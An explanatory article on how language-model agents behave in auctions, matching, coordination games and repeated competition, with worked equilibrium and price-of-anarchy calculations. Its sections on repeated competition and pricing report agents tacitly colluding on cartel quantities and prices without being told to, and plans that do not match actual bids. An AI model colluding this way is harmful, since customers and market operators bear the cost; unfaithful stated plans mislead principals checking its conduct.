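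| Bidder | First-price, sealed | Second-price, sealed | Second-price, sealed, related valuations | Clock, related valuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 9.6 | 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 1.3 (exits hidden) |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.4 | No bids |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.1 | Too few bids |

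The sealed-bid figures come from 270 to 291 bids for GPT-4o and about 90 for each of the other models. The clock figures come from 106 bids for GPT-4o and 46 each for Claude and Gemini. The human figures are reconstructions from published averages, so small differences between people and models mean little.

Clock auctions reduced errors for all three models that produced enough clock bids. GPT-5-mini, the only reasoning model in the group, bid almost perfectly in the sealed auctions but never completed a clock auction, because its output gave the dominant strategy instead of a response at each price. Clock auctions also need many more model calls than sealed bids. With one-cent steps, the slot auction would take about 65 rounds before B quit, and the computation may cost more than a 90-cent call is worth.

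People usually bid too much in second-price auctions, but 81% of GPT-4o's inaccurate bids and all of Gemini's were too low. Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, mostly bid too high when valuations were independent.

GPT-5-mini was much less accurate when the item had one common value that each bidder could only estimate. Its errors were 15% under second-price rules and 30% under first-price rules, on 30 bids each. In these auctions the bidder with the most optimistic estimate tends to win, so a careful bidder has to allow for the fact that, if it wins, its estimate was probably too high. The same applies to agents that bid for a tool of unknown quality.

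Shah and colleagues also kept the sealed-bid format but described it to the agents as a clock auction, telling each agent to treat its bid as the price at which it would automatically exit. Average error fell from 11.8% to 6.2% for GPT-4o and from 8.1% to 7.1% for Claude, but rose from 5.0% to 9.3% for Gemini. They explain the exception by saying that Gemini was already bidding close to truthfully and had little room to improve. That would explain why Gemini's error didn't fall, but not why it nearly doubled.

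### How the description of the rules changes bids

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (*Engineering Simplicity*, 2026) studied GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. They chose older models because they wanted bidders that still made enough mistakes to correct. The study shares authors and three models with the study by Shah and colleagues, so it isn't fully independent confirmation.

The auctions again had three bidders with valuations from $0 to $49. In the sealed format, the average bid was below the valuation by $0.50 for Claude, $1.60 for Gemini, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma. In the clock format, the shortfalls were $0.10, $1.20, $0.50 and $0.30. Bidders in the clock format couldn't see when rivals quit, so the improvement can't have come from watching them. These averages understate the errors in the sealed format, because bids above and below the valuation cancel out.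 Claude's bids were typically off by about $2.

GPT-4o's bids also barely responded to the payment rule. With three bidders, the theoretical bid is 67% of the valuation in a first-price auction, 100% in a second-price auction and 200% in a third-price auction, where the winner pays the third-highest bid. GPT-4o's average bids were 82%, 88% and 88%. Across the four models, the most common written plan in the sealed second-price auction was to bid just below the valuation to keep a profit margin. This makes sense when winners pay their own bids, but in a second-price auction it only risks losing a profitable deal.

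GPT-4o changes its bidding in response to some auction rules. In a simulated online marketplace, Shah and colleagues compared a fixed closing time with a rule that extends the auction after a late bid. The eventual winner made its decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions with a fixed close, and in 2 of 30 with the extension rule. People on real auction sites also tend to bid late more often when the closing time is fixed.

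Zhu and colleagues then kept the sealed second-price format and changed only the prompt. The table gives the average size of the error across the four models.

| Change to the prompt | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| Sets out what happens if the agent wins or loses, and notes that its bid doesn't set the price | $3.20 | $1.29 |
| States that the bid determines whether the agent wins and not what it pays | $3.20 | $1.95 |
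| States that all bidders are rational and know this of each other | $3.16 | $2.13 |
| Asks for the worst case of each possible bid | $3.24 | $3.07 |
| Describes the price as a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid | $3.20 | $3.55 |
| Asks what the other bidders will do | $3.16 | $3.93 |
| Tells the agent to be averse to risk | $3.20 | $4.71 |

Telling the models the relevant fact about the rules helped more than asking them to think more. A truthful bidder doesn't need to predict its rivals' bids, and the models that tried to predict them bid worse. The evidence for the two most useful descriptions is moderate. Each passes a conventional significance test on its own, but both narrowly miss the 5% level after a correction for all 20 prompts.

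Each agent wrote a short plan before bidding, but changes in the plans did not match changes in the bids. Telling agents that their bid doesn't set the price improved their bids, yet none of the 600 plans written after that statement repeated it. The prompt about worst cases raised the share of plans that mentioned them from 2% to 43%, with almost no effect on bids. A sensible-sounding plan is therefore weak evidence that an agent bids truthfully, and a principal that wants to know has to compare the agent's bids with its valuations.

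The study found a similar pattern without payments. In *deferred acceptance*, a procedure for matching students to schools, ranking the schools truthfully is a dominant strategy. The models put 4.2% of school pairs in the wrong order. Telling them that a rejection only moves the student to the next choice reduced this to 0.2%, while telling them to think one rejection ahead raised it to 7.8%. Zhu and colleagues also tried an obviously strategy-proof version, in which the model answers questions about one school at a time. Although this version is meant to make the best choice obvious, Claude 3.5 Haiku still made errors in 16 of 194 decisions.

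### Newer models

An appendix to *Engineering Simplicity* reports results for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Under the standard description, their average error was 3 cents on valuations of up to $49, and many of their plans contained a correct proof that truthful bidding is a dominant strategy. In this simple auction, these models behaved almost exactly as theory predicts. The group doesn't include the strongest models of autumn 2026, but those are unlikely to do worse on the same prompt.

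However, the result depended on the prompt's wording. When the prompt described the price as a "price to win" set by the highest rival bid, Claude Sonnet 5 stopped bidding exactly truthfully, and its average error rose to $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, and the two GPT-5 models were unaffected. Although the description was accurate, Sonnet 5 mistook the auction for a first-price auction and derived the equilibrium bid for that format, which is two-thirds of the valuation with three bidders. One-third of the average valuation is about $8.20, so an average error of $8.70 is roughly what would result if Sonnet 5 used this formula almost every time.

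Older models and Sonnet 5 thus both planned for the wrong auction and then carried out the plan. When one of the four older models named a bid in its plan, it submitted nearly the same bid. *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026) found a different problem in small open reasoning models that had to choose a bid from a set of options. Their losses came mostly from limits on the length of their reasoning, from the way the experiment extracted the final answer, and from the final choice itself. Sometimes a model wrote down the best option and then picked another. Faulty arithmetic accounted for little of the loss.

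### Efficient outcomes can hide untruthful bids

Albayaydh and Zhao ran the 90/65/40 auction 30 times each with Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time. Both models are small by 2026 standards, so the results show how much models can differ rather than how current agents usually behave.

| Model | Slot went to A | A bid exactly 90 | Range of A's bids |
|---|---|---|---|
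| Llama 3.1 8B | 30 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 75 to 100 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 | Always 90 |

The auction was perfectly efficient with both models because A valued the slot 25 cents more than B did. If B bids 65, A wins with any bid above 65 and pays 65, so neither the winner nor the price shows whether A bid truthfully. If their valuations had been closer, an untruthful bid could have changed the outcome. If B valued the slot at 80, A would lose with a bid of 75, and total welfare would be 80 instead of 90. If B valued it at 95, A would win with a bid of 100 but pay 95 for a slot worth 90 to it.

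An operator that records only who wins could therefore conclude that its agents bid honestly when they don't. Even a full record of bids wouldn't show whether they were honest, because the operator doesn't know the valuations. The principal or the model's developer has to test this by assigning valuations and comparing the bids with them. The test can also give wrong results. In Albayaydh and Zhao's first run, Llama 4 Scout looked less truthful than it was because their software read the first number in each answer as the bid, even when that number was only the label of a reasoning step.

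The difference between the two models also matters when a company replaces one model with another. If A's principal has written 100 in the prompt to offset the old model's low bids, a new model that bids truthfully will bid 100 and overpay whenever the best rival bid is between 90 and 100. If B replaces an agent that bid 57 with one that bids 65, A pays 8 cents more for the same slot, although A has changed nothing. In both cases A may keep winning, and the efficiency record will look the same as before. Claude Sonnet 5's misreading suggests that a company should also repeat the test when it rewrites the auction instructions.

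### What the errors cost

One could reply that small errors hardly matter, and for a single bidder the arithmetic largely supports this. Suppose the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 cents, and an agent bids *e* cents below its valuation. The error matters only if the highest rival bid falls within those *e* cents. That happens with probability *e*/100, and the agent then forgoes a gain of *e*/2 on average. The expected cost is

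(*e*/100) × (*e*/2) = *e*²/200 cents.

Zhu and colleagues found an average error of $3.20, which corresponds to about 6.5 cents on this scale. An error of that size costs the agent 0.2 cents per auction, or about half of one percent of the 40.5 cents that an honest agent with a valuation of 90 cents would gain on average.

Because the cost grows with the square of the error, occasional large errors cost more than frequent small ones with the same average. An agent that is off by 30 cents in one auction out of ten and exact in the other nine loses ten times as much as an agent that is always off by 3 cents. Some bids by the older models were off by $10 to $20, or roughly 20 to 41 cents on this scale, and each error of that size has an expected cost of 2 to 8 cents.

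Applying the observed errors to the slot auction also shows who bears the cost.

| Bids by A, B and C | Winner | Price | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 65, 40 (all truthful) | A | 65 | 90 |
| 75, 65, 40 (A makes Llama 3.1 8B's lowest bid) | A | 65 | 90 |
| 79, 57, 35 (all bid 88%, like GPT-4o) | A | 57 | 90 |
| 60, 43, 27 (all make Sonnet 5's mistake) | A | 43 | 90 |
| 60, 65, 40 (only A makes that mistake) | B | 60 | 65 |

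When every agent makes the same proportional error, A still wins the slot, but the operator loses 8 cents of revenue in the GPT-4o case and 22 cents in the Sonnet 5 case. An error in the second-highest bid changes the price by the same amount, so even small errors can matter to a tool seller that depends on auction revenue.

The loss is largest in the last row, where A runs on a model that misreads the rules and its rivals run on models that don't. B wins, A's principal forgoes a gain of 25 cents, and social welfare falls by 28%. Agents from different companies will often run on different models, but neither Albayaydh and Zhao nor Shah and colleagues mixed models within an auction.

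## Whether equilibria exist and whether agents reach them

In a second-price auction, agent A can bid 90 without predicting what B and C will do. But in most dealings between agents, the best move depends on what the others choose, so game theorists look for a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that at least one exists in every game with finitely many players, finitely many actions for each player and fixed payoffs.

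The equilibrium may require *mixed strategies*, in which a player chooses its action at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose two agents each choose one of two identical servers. The first agent wants to share a server with the second so that it can observe the second's traffic, and the second wants to avoid the first. Whichever servers they choose, one of them would rather switch. The only equilibrium is for each agent to choose each server with probability 1/2.

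### Open-ended text and new tools

A game that isn't finite may have no equilibrium. When the operator in the slot example gave the slot away to the highest report, the game had an equilibrium only because no report could exceed 100. Without that limit, an agent could bring its probability of winning as close to 1 as it liked by reporting a large enough number, whatever fixed strategies the other two used. In an equilibrium, all three agents would therefore have to win with probability 1, which is impossible because there is only one slot.

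Nash's theorem still applies in principle when agents write free text, because a model's output has a maximum length and consists of tokens (words or fragments of words) from a finite vocabulary, so the number of possible messages is finite. This is little help in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ possible messages of just ten tokens, which is too many to check for profitable deviations.

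Adding a tool changes the game. If two agents are in equilibrium with their current tools and a server adds a new one, one of the agents may gain by deviating. The theorem guarantees that the enlarged game also has an equilibrium, but it does not guarantee that the agents are in one.

An operator can make the game finite by fixing the list of allowed calls. Three tools that each accept one of 20 listed inputs give an agent 60 possible calls, or 61 actions if it may also do nothing. Number fields need an upper limit and a smallest step. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) applies the same restriction to prompts. If each principal chooses from a finite list of prompts, an equilibrium exists, though it may require principals to choose at random from their lists. This equilibrium guarantees only that no principal can gain by switching to another prompt on its own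 list. Zhu also shows that, against a fixed opponent, the best listed prompt never does better than choosing actions directly, and it may do worse if no listed prompt makes the model act optimally.

### A Bayesian equilibrium for cooperating models

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Debate to Equilibrium*, claim that their system has a *Bayesian* Nash equilibrium, in which each player does the best it can given its beliefs about the others' private information. Several models answer the same question separately, and a coordinating model suggests a strategy beforehand and merges the answers afterwards. The proof avoids the problem of open-ended text by leaving the text out of each model's "action". The action is instead a pair of settings, the randomness of the model's word choice (its temperature) and a penalty for repetition, both of which have upper and lower limits.

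The existence proof uses Glicksberg's theorem, which extends Nash's result to continuous ranges of actions. It needs rewards that change smoothly with the settings and are *quasi-concave*, which for a single setting means having no second peak. Xie and colleagues attribute quasi-concavity to their reward design, which combines a score on the task, similarity to the coordinator's answer and a measure of contribution to the group. These do not obviously rule out a second peak. A model could score well at a low temperature by giving its most likely answer and again at a higher one by finding an unusual solution. An equilibrium still exists if players may randomize, because Glicksberg's theorem does not need quasi-concavity in that case.

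The claim that training reaches the equilibrium is less well supported. The proof shows that training settles at a point where small adjustments no longer reduce the error, then assumes that at any such point each model's estimates of future reward are exactly right for the best available policy. This assumes most of what the proof needs to show, because neural networks can stop improving while their estimates are still wrong.

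Xie and colleagues report that their system beat other multi-model methods by 11.2% on average across six benchmarks. This result is a good reason to use the system, but it doesn't show that the models reached an equilibrium, where none could gain by changing its own settings. The models also train towards a shared objective, so the equilibrium argument doesn't apply to agents from rival companies.

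### Choosing among several equilibria

Knowing that an equilibrium exists does little to predict what agents will do when a game has many equilibria. Suppose two agents need to exchange a file and can do so only if they independently choose the same storage tool. Tool X is the better one. The table gives each agent's payoff in cents.

| | Other agent chooses X | Other agent chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
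| Agent chooses X | 10 | 0 |
| Agent chooses Y | 0 | 6 |

The game has three equilibria. In the first, both agents choose X and social welfare is 20. In the second, both choose Y and welfare is only 12, but an agent that switched to X alone would see its payoff drop from 6 to 0. In the third, each agent chooses X with probability 3/8. Either tool then gives an agent an average payoff of 3.75 (10 × 3/8 = 6 × 5/8), so neither can gain by switching. Welfare is 7.5, and the agents choose different tools 47% of the time. Nash's theorem guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will reach the one with welfare of 20.

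If both tools paid 10, the payoffs would give no reason to choose one over the other. People often solve such problems with a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to coordinate, the leading open-weight models kept up with people on the Amsterdam questions but did clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where cultural knowledge mattered more.

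More reasoning did not help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then chose the first option in a shuffled list. This could matter for tool choice, because each host assembles its own list of tools, so two agents may see X and Y in different orders. But Aharon and colleagues found that asking the models for the most culturally relevant option raised their performance to human level or above.

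### Copies of one model

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested thirteen models in about 53,000 one-round games without communication. Each agent saw the payoffs, knew that the others ran on the same model, and was instructed to maximize its own reward. It then stated how likely it was to choose each action.

The score is 1 for the best joint outcome, 0 for the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 for the worst possible outcome. In the file example, a welfare of 7.5 scores 0. If both agents chose Y, they would score (12 − 7.5)/(20 − 7.5) = 0.36, and if both chose X, they would score 1. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, so models can "beat Nash" on this scale just by playing a better equilibrium.

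In the prisoner's dilemma, a positive score reflects cooperation. Each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so any cooperation departs from the equilibrium, even though both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Cooperation can still make sense between copies of one model, since neither copy is likely to switch to defecting alone. Companies would take a risk by relying on the same reasoning with each other, because a rival could falsely claim to run on the same model.

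Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1 in four of them, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, including the prisoner's dilemma. The eleven open-weight models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, did much worse when the agents had to choose different actions, and several scored below −0.5. Two agents with this weakness would call the same rate-limited server and leave another unused.

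Sinishaw and colleagues also ran games between two teams of two or three agents each, and the models found these larger groups harder. With three actions to choose from, most models scored below zero in nearly every kind of game, and the best score was 0.24. The researchers left out the two hosted models because of cost, so it is unclear whether stronger models have the same difficulty.

### Teams that agents say they would not leave

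*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studies six agents that sorted themselves into teams to answer questions. Two ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B. One agent at a time could join another team or work alone. A division into teams is *Nash-stable* if no agent prefers to move.

A stable division of agents into teams may not exist. In one of the paper's examples, a strong agent earns 0.85 alone, a weak agent earns 0.25 alone, and each earns 0.32 if they work together. The weak agent gains by joining the strong one, and the strong one then gains by leaving. This is consistent with Nash's theorem, which guarantees an equilibrium only when agents can choose at random, whereas a division into teams gives each agent a definite place.

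The study ran 400 episodes under each of six conditions. In two conditions, simple rules or chance assigned the teams. The table shows the other four.

| How the agents decided | Same answer when asked again | Stable episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 64% | 41.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 74% | 58.4% |
| Majority of several lines of reasoning | 79% | 62.7% |
| Prompt about abilities, costs and shares | 86% | 73.2% |

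(No whole number of episodes out of 400 gives 58.4%, so the paper presumably averaged in some other way.)

Guo and colleagues compare the 73.2% with a theoretical lower bound. They count about 15 decisions that must all be consistent, five of them close calls with a consistency of 0.86 and ten easy ones with 0.98. They multiply by 0.90, the chance that agents with consistent preferences reach a stable division:

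0.86⁵ × 0.98¹⁰ × 0.90 ≈ 0.35.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the decisions are independent. Agents running on the same model probably make similar mistakes, which would tend to raise the true chance of 15 consistent answers above the product. This would only make the bound more cautious.

The factor of 0.90 is a bigger problem, because Guo and colleagues estimated it from the same episodes that the bound is supposed to predict. Their theoretical formula gives 0.38 instead, which lowers the bound to 0.14. Even that figure relies on their claim that if an agent's payoffs from two teams differ, they differ by at least 0.08. By their published ability scores, the first GPT-4 agent's payoff with the other GPT-4 agent differs from its payoff with the first Claude agent by only about 0.003. Replacing 0.08 with 0.003 lowers the bound to below 0.01.

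The payoffs also undermine the 73.2% figure. A team's value is the average of its best scores in mathematics, facts and logic, minus a coordination cost of 0.15 × (team size)^1.3, and the members share it equally. Every agent therefore earns more than 0.51 alone, less than 0.20 in any pair, and even less in larger teams. The only stable division is all six agents working alone, yet the teams in the experiment averaged 2.1 members.

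The study counted an episode as stable when the models said they would stay, even if their payoffs gave them a reason to leave. The results suggest that models that answer consistently are more likely to settle into teams, but they don't show that the models reached an equilibrium of the game in the theorem.

### Regret and what low regret leads to

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn from earlier rounds. *Regret* measures how much better a player would have done with the best single fixed action. If *s*ᵗ is the combination of actions in round *t*, player *i*'s average regret after *T* rounds is

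*R*ᵢ = maxₐ (1/*T*) Σₜ *u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*₋ᵢᵗ) − (1/*T*) Σₜ *u*ᵢ(*s*ᵗ).

Suppose an agent in the file example chooses X four times while its partner chooses Y, Y, Y and X. The agent earns 10 cents but would have earned 18 by always choosing Y, so its average regret is (18 − 10)/4 = 2 cents per round.

If every player's average regret vanishes, play approaches the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a probability distribution μ over joint actions from which no player gains by committing in advance to one fixed action:

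E_μ[*u*ᵢ(*s*)] ≥ E_μ[*u*ᵢ(*a*, *s*₋ᵢ)] for every player *i* and action *a*.

Suppose one round is drawn at random from the record of all *T* rounds. Player *i*'s expected payoff is then the average it actually earned, and its expected payoff from committing to action *a* is the average that *a* would have earned against the same moves by the others. The best such commitment therefore improves on actual play by exactly *R*ᵢ. If no player's regret exceeds ε, no player can gain more than ε by committing, so the record satisfies the definition up to an error of ε. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) notes that the player with the largest regret determines how fast this error shrinks.

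These equilibria are easier to reach than Nash equilibria. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that many standard learning algorithms lead to them, even though the algorithms weren't designed for strategic settings, while finding a Nash equilibrium can be computationally intractable even with two players. But the set can be large. In the file example, it includes all three Nash equilibria and a pattern in which both agents alternate between X and Y. That pattern pays each agent 8 cents on average, compared with 5 for always choosing X and 3 for always choosing Y. Low regret therefore doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents reach, although it is enough for some of the welfare bounds in the next section.

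Early evidence on language models was fairly encouraging. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that average regret shrank over time in a large portion of the decision problems it tested and in repeated games. These results come from the easiest case, in which the agent learns after each round what every action would have earned. An agent that calls one search tool usually doesn't find out what the others would have returned, so it must sometimes try tools that may be worse to learn what they return.

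### Repeated competition

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) studies whether agents based on Gemini 3.1 Pro converge to a Nash equilibrium when they compete repeatedly. One of its two games is a version of Cournot competition, in which firms choose quantities. With two agents and a total quantity of *X*, an agent that chooses *x* earns *x*(15 − *X*), which is the profit of a firm with no costs that sells at a price of 15 − *X*. The table treats the agents as such firms and adds their customers' gain, which is *X*²/2 for this demand curve.

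| Quantities | Price | Profit of each agent | Customers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 (Nash equilibrium) | 5 | 25 and 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 3.75 and 3.75 (highest joint profit) | 7.5 | 28.1 and 28.1 | 28.1 | 84.4 |
| 5.625 and 3.75 (one agent deviates) | 5.625 | 31.6 and 21.1 | 43.9 | 96.7 |

In one run, both agents began at the Nash equilibrium quantity of 5. Agent 1 cut its quantity to 4 in the second round and then to 3.75, the quantity each member of a cartel would choose. Agent 2 followed, and both chose 3.75 by the fifth round.

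By the usual measure, each agent then had a regret of about 3.5 per round, because it could have earned 31.6 instead of 28.1 by choosing 5.625 while its rival stayed at 3.75. Agents with vanishing regret could not keep up this pattern. However, regret is calculated with the rival's moves held fixed, and these agents reacted to each other. When the researchers forced the rival's quantity up to 5.625, the agent raised its own to 5. When they then forced the rival's quantity down to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75.

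The threat of retaliation can turn the cartel outcome into an equilibrium of the *repeated* game. If both agents will return to 5 forever after any deviation, deviating gains 3.5 once and costs 3.1 in every later round. When there is no known final round, deviating is therefore unprofitable as long as an agent values the next round's profit at least 53% as much as the current one's. With a known final round, fully rational players reason backwards and choose 5 throughout. The Gemini agents cooperated until near the end, rose to 4.5 in the ninth round and chose their best response in the last.

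The prompt had a large effect in both games. Agents told to maximize profit in only the current round reached the Nash equilibrium. Agents given a goal covering many rounds and no further advice changed their actions slowly, and the result depended on their first moves.

In the second game, where agents bid for shares of a fixed resource, clear cooperation appeared after a prompt that was close to an instruction to cooperate. The prompt included an explanation that everyone gains if all bids fall together, and instructions to signal with a low bid and punish rivals that exploited it. One agent cut its bid from the equilibrium level of 0.5 to 0.1. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9 instead of 0.5. This is evidence that agents can carry out a collusive plan without exchanging messages, but weak evidence that they would devise one themselves.

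Yao and colleagues explain the behaviour with a formula in which each agent also values its rivals' profits and equal quantities. The formula has two adjustable weights for each observed action, so it can fit almost any sequence of moves. They report only a few runs. Cooperation broke down when agents in larger groups saw only the total of everyone's actions.

### Stable prices that harm customers

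Yao and colleagues call 3.75 each the social optimum because they count only the agents' profits. If the agents are sellers, moving from 5 to 3.75 raises their joint profit by 6.2 and costs their customers 21.9. In the resource game, the agents' savings come out of the network operator's revenue. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can profit by deviating, but the customers can't upset the equilibrium because they aren't players.

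Pricing algorithms can reach such outcomes without instructions to collude. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews research in which independent learning programs that saw only their own past profits settled on prices above the competitive level. Some of the research it covers found that the outcome depends on whether the program also learns what other prices would have earned, the information regret-minimizing methods use. The review also cites evidence from German petrol stations that margins in local markets with two firms rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

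Language models may not need a long learning period to collude. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes an experiment by Fish and colleagues as the first to test whether language-model agents collude on price without being told to. Yao and colleagues cite the same research as evidence that prices can exceed the competitive level. Agents can also divide a market instead of raising a shared price. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which language-model firms with a memory of earlier rounds specialized in different products without communicating.

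Competition law is poorly suited to such cases because it generally requires an agreement between firms, and here there may be no message and no person who intended to collude. Such collusion may be easier to disrupt than to prosecute. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that language-model agents colluded readily with each other, but not with a Q-learning agent, a simpler program that learns by trial and error. The language model tried to signal cooperation through its prices, but the Q-learning agent could not interpret the signals, and prices did not settle within 1,000 periods.

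The paper suggests that regulators encourage competing firms to use different kinds of algorithm. But Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family coordinate better, so the differences that keep two sellers from settling on a high price could also make useful coordination harder, such as two agents choosing the same storage tool.

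## How much welfare is lost when agents share tools and trade

Even agents that don't collude can waste much of what they could gain together, because each one ignores the delays and missed deals it causes for the others. The *price of anarchy* measures this loss as the total cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost, so a value of 1 means selfish behaviour wastes nothing. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou defined it in 1999, according to Roughgarden's lecture *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (2016).

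### Congestion at a shared tool

Suppose a very large number of agents each need to make one call and can use either of two tools. The fixed tool always takes 1 second. The shared tool takes *x* seconds when a fraction *x* of the agents uses it. As long as any agents use the fixed tool, *x* is less than 1, so they would save time by switching. In the only equilibrium, all agents use the shared tool and wait 1 second.

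A planner who could assign the agents would minimize the average wait,

*x* · *x* + (1 − *x*) · 1 = *x*² − *x* + 1.

The slope of this expression is 2*x* − 1, which is zero at *x* = 1/2. Half the agents then wait 1 second and the other half wait 1/2 second, for an average of 3/4 second. The price of anarchy is 1 ÷ (3/4) = 4/3. Nobody waits longer under the planner's assignment than in the equilibrium, but the assignment isn't stable, because each agent on the fixed tool would rather switch.

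Charging agents the equivalent of half a second of waiting to use the shared tool would fix this. Agents would then be indifferent between the two tools when *x* + 1/2 = 1, which puts half of them on each. The charge equals the delay that one more user imposes on everyone else, which is also the principle behind a VCG payment. It works only if the operator knows how much money a second is worth to the agents.

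Roughgarden and Tardos proved in 2000 that the worst-case ratio is 4/3 for networks of tools of any size, provided that each agent is a negligible part of the traffic and every delay is *affine*, meaning a constant plus a multiple of the load. The ratio can be much higher when delays are not affine. If the shared tool takes *x*¹⁰ seconds, it is fast until nearly everyone uses it. The equilibrium wait is still 1 second, but the best possible average falls to about 0.28, so the ratio rises to 3.5. Waiting times at a real server tend to climb steeply as it nears capacity, so the 4/3 bound is probably too optimistic for a busy server.

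A new tool can also reduce welfare. This example uses the delays from a small network in Roughgarden's lecture. Two agents must each retrieve some data and then analyse it.

| Tool | Seconds with one user | Seconds with two users |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Retrieval 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Analysis 1 | 12 | 12 |
| Analysis 2 | 5 | 10 |

At first the output of Retrieval 1 works only with Analysis 1, and that of Retrieval 2 only with Analysis 2. One agent takes each route, and they need 14 and 10 seconds, 24 in total. Neither would gain by switching. Then somebody publishes a free, instant converter that lets agents pass data from Retrieval 1 to Analysis 2. The slower agent uses it and cuts its time from 14 seconds to 12. This slows the other agent to 15 seconds, so it uses the converter too, and both end up needing 14, or 28 in total. Neither can do better by going back. The converter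 has raised the price of anarchy from 1 to 7/6, an effect traffic engineers know as Braess's paradox.

### The smoothness argument

These ratios assume that the agents reach an equilibrium, but the evidence in the previous section gives little reason to take that for granted. *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy* (Roughgarden, 2015) shows that many such bounds hold without that assumption.

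Let *C*ᵢ(*s*) be agent *i*'s cost when the agents choose the combination of actions *s*, and let *C*(*s*) be the total. A game is (λ, μ)-*smooth* if, for every two combinations *s* and *s*\*,

Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ) ≤ λ *C*(*s*\*) + μ *C*(*s*).

Here *s* is what the agents are doing now, and *s*\* is the best possible plan. The left side adds up the cost each agent would have if it switched to its part in the plan while the others stayed put. The condition limits how large this sum can be compared with the costs of the plan and of current play.

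If *s* is a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by moving to its part in the plan alone, so

*C*(*s*) = Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*s*) ≤ Σᵢ *C*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ\*, *s*₋ᵢ) ≤ λ *C*(*s*\*) + μ *C*(*s*).

Subtracting μ *C*(*s*) from both ends and dividing by 1 − μ, which has to be positive, gives

*C*(*s*) ≤ λ/(1 − μ) · *C*(*s*\*).

The price of anarchy is therefore at most λ/(1 − μ).

The remaining work is to find λ and μ. Roughgarden does this for games in which each agent is a whole unit of traffic (*atomic* games) and delays are affine. Suppose that *z* agents now use a tool and that *y* agents would use it under the plan. An agent that moves to this tool alone finds at most *z* + 1 users there, itself included. If each user adds 1 second, the *y* agents together contribute at most *y*(*z* + 1) to the left side of the condition. For all whole numbers *y* and *z*,

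*y*(*z* + 1) ≤ (5/3)*y*² + (1/3)*z*².

Here *y*² is the tool's share of the plan's total waiting time, because *y* agents each wait *y* seconds, and *z*² is its share of the current total. Summing over all the tools shows that the game is (5/3, 1/3)-smooth, so the bound is (5/3)/(2/3) = 5/2. The same steps work for any affine delay.

In the converter example, the agents' current total is 28 seconds. If each agent switched alone to its part in the plan, their times would add up to 16 + 15 = 31 seconds. The smoothness condition allows up to (5/3) × 24 + (1/3) × 28 ≈ 49 seconds, so the example is well within the bound.

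Some games reach 5/2. One example has three agents and six tools, a *G* and an *H* for each agent, and every tool takes as many seconds as it has users. Each agent can finish its task either with its own *G* and *H*, or with the next agent's *G* and both of the other agents' *H* tools. When all three use their own tools, each needs 2 seconds, for a total of 6. If they all use the others' tools instead, each needs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5 seconds and the total is 15 seconds, 5/2 times as many. An agent that switched back to its own tools while the others stayed put would share its *G* with one agent and its *H* with two. It would still need 2 + 3 = 5 seconds, so it has no reason to switch.

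### Agents that never settle

The proof uses the equilibrium only once, to say that an agent pays no more than it would pay by following the plan alone. Agents with small regret, which over many rounds do almost as well as their best fixed action, come close to meeting that requirement. If agent *i*'s average regret is *R*ᵢ, its average cost is at most *R*ᵢ above what it would have paid by always choosing *s*ᵢ\*. Writing *C̄* for the average total cost over all rounds, the chain of inequalities becomes

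*C̄* ≤ λ *C*(*s*\*) + μ *C̄* + Σᵢ *R*ᵢ, and so *C̄* ≤ (λ *C*(*s*\*) + Σᵢ *R*ᵢ)/(1 − μ).

With affine delays, the bound is 2.5 times the lowest possible total delay plus 1.5 times the sum of the agents' regrets. Ten agents with an average regret of 0.1 seconds each therefore add 1.5 seconds to the bound. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) states the general result that the bound covers every coarse correlated equilibrium and worsens only in proportion to ε when players can gain up to ε by deviating.

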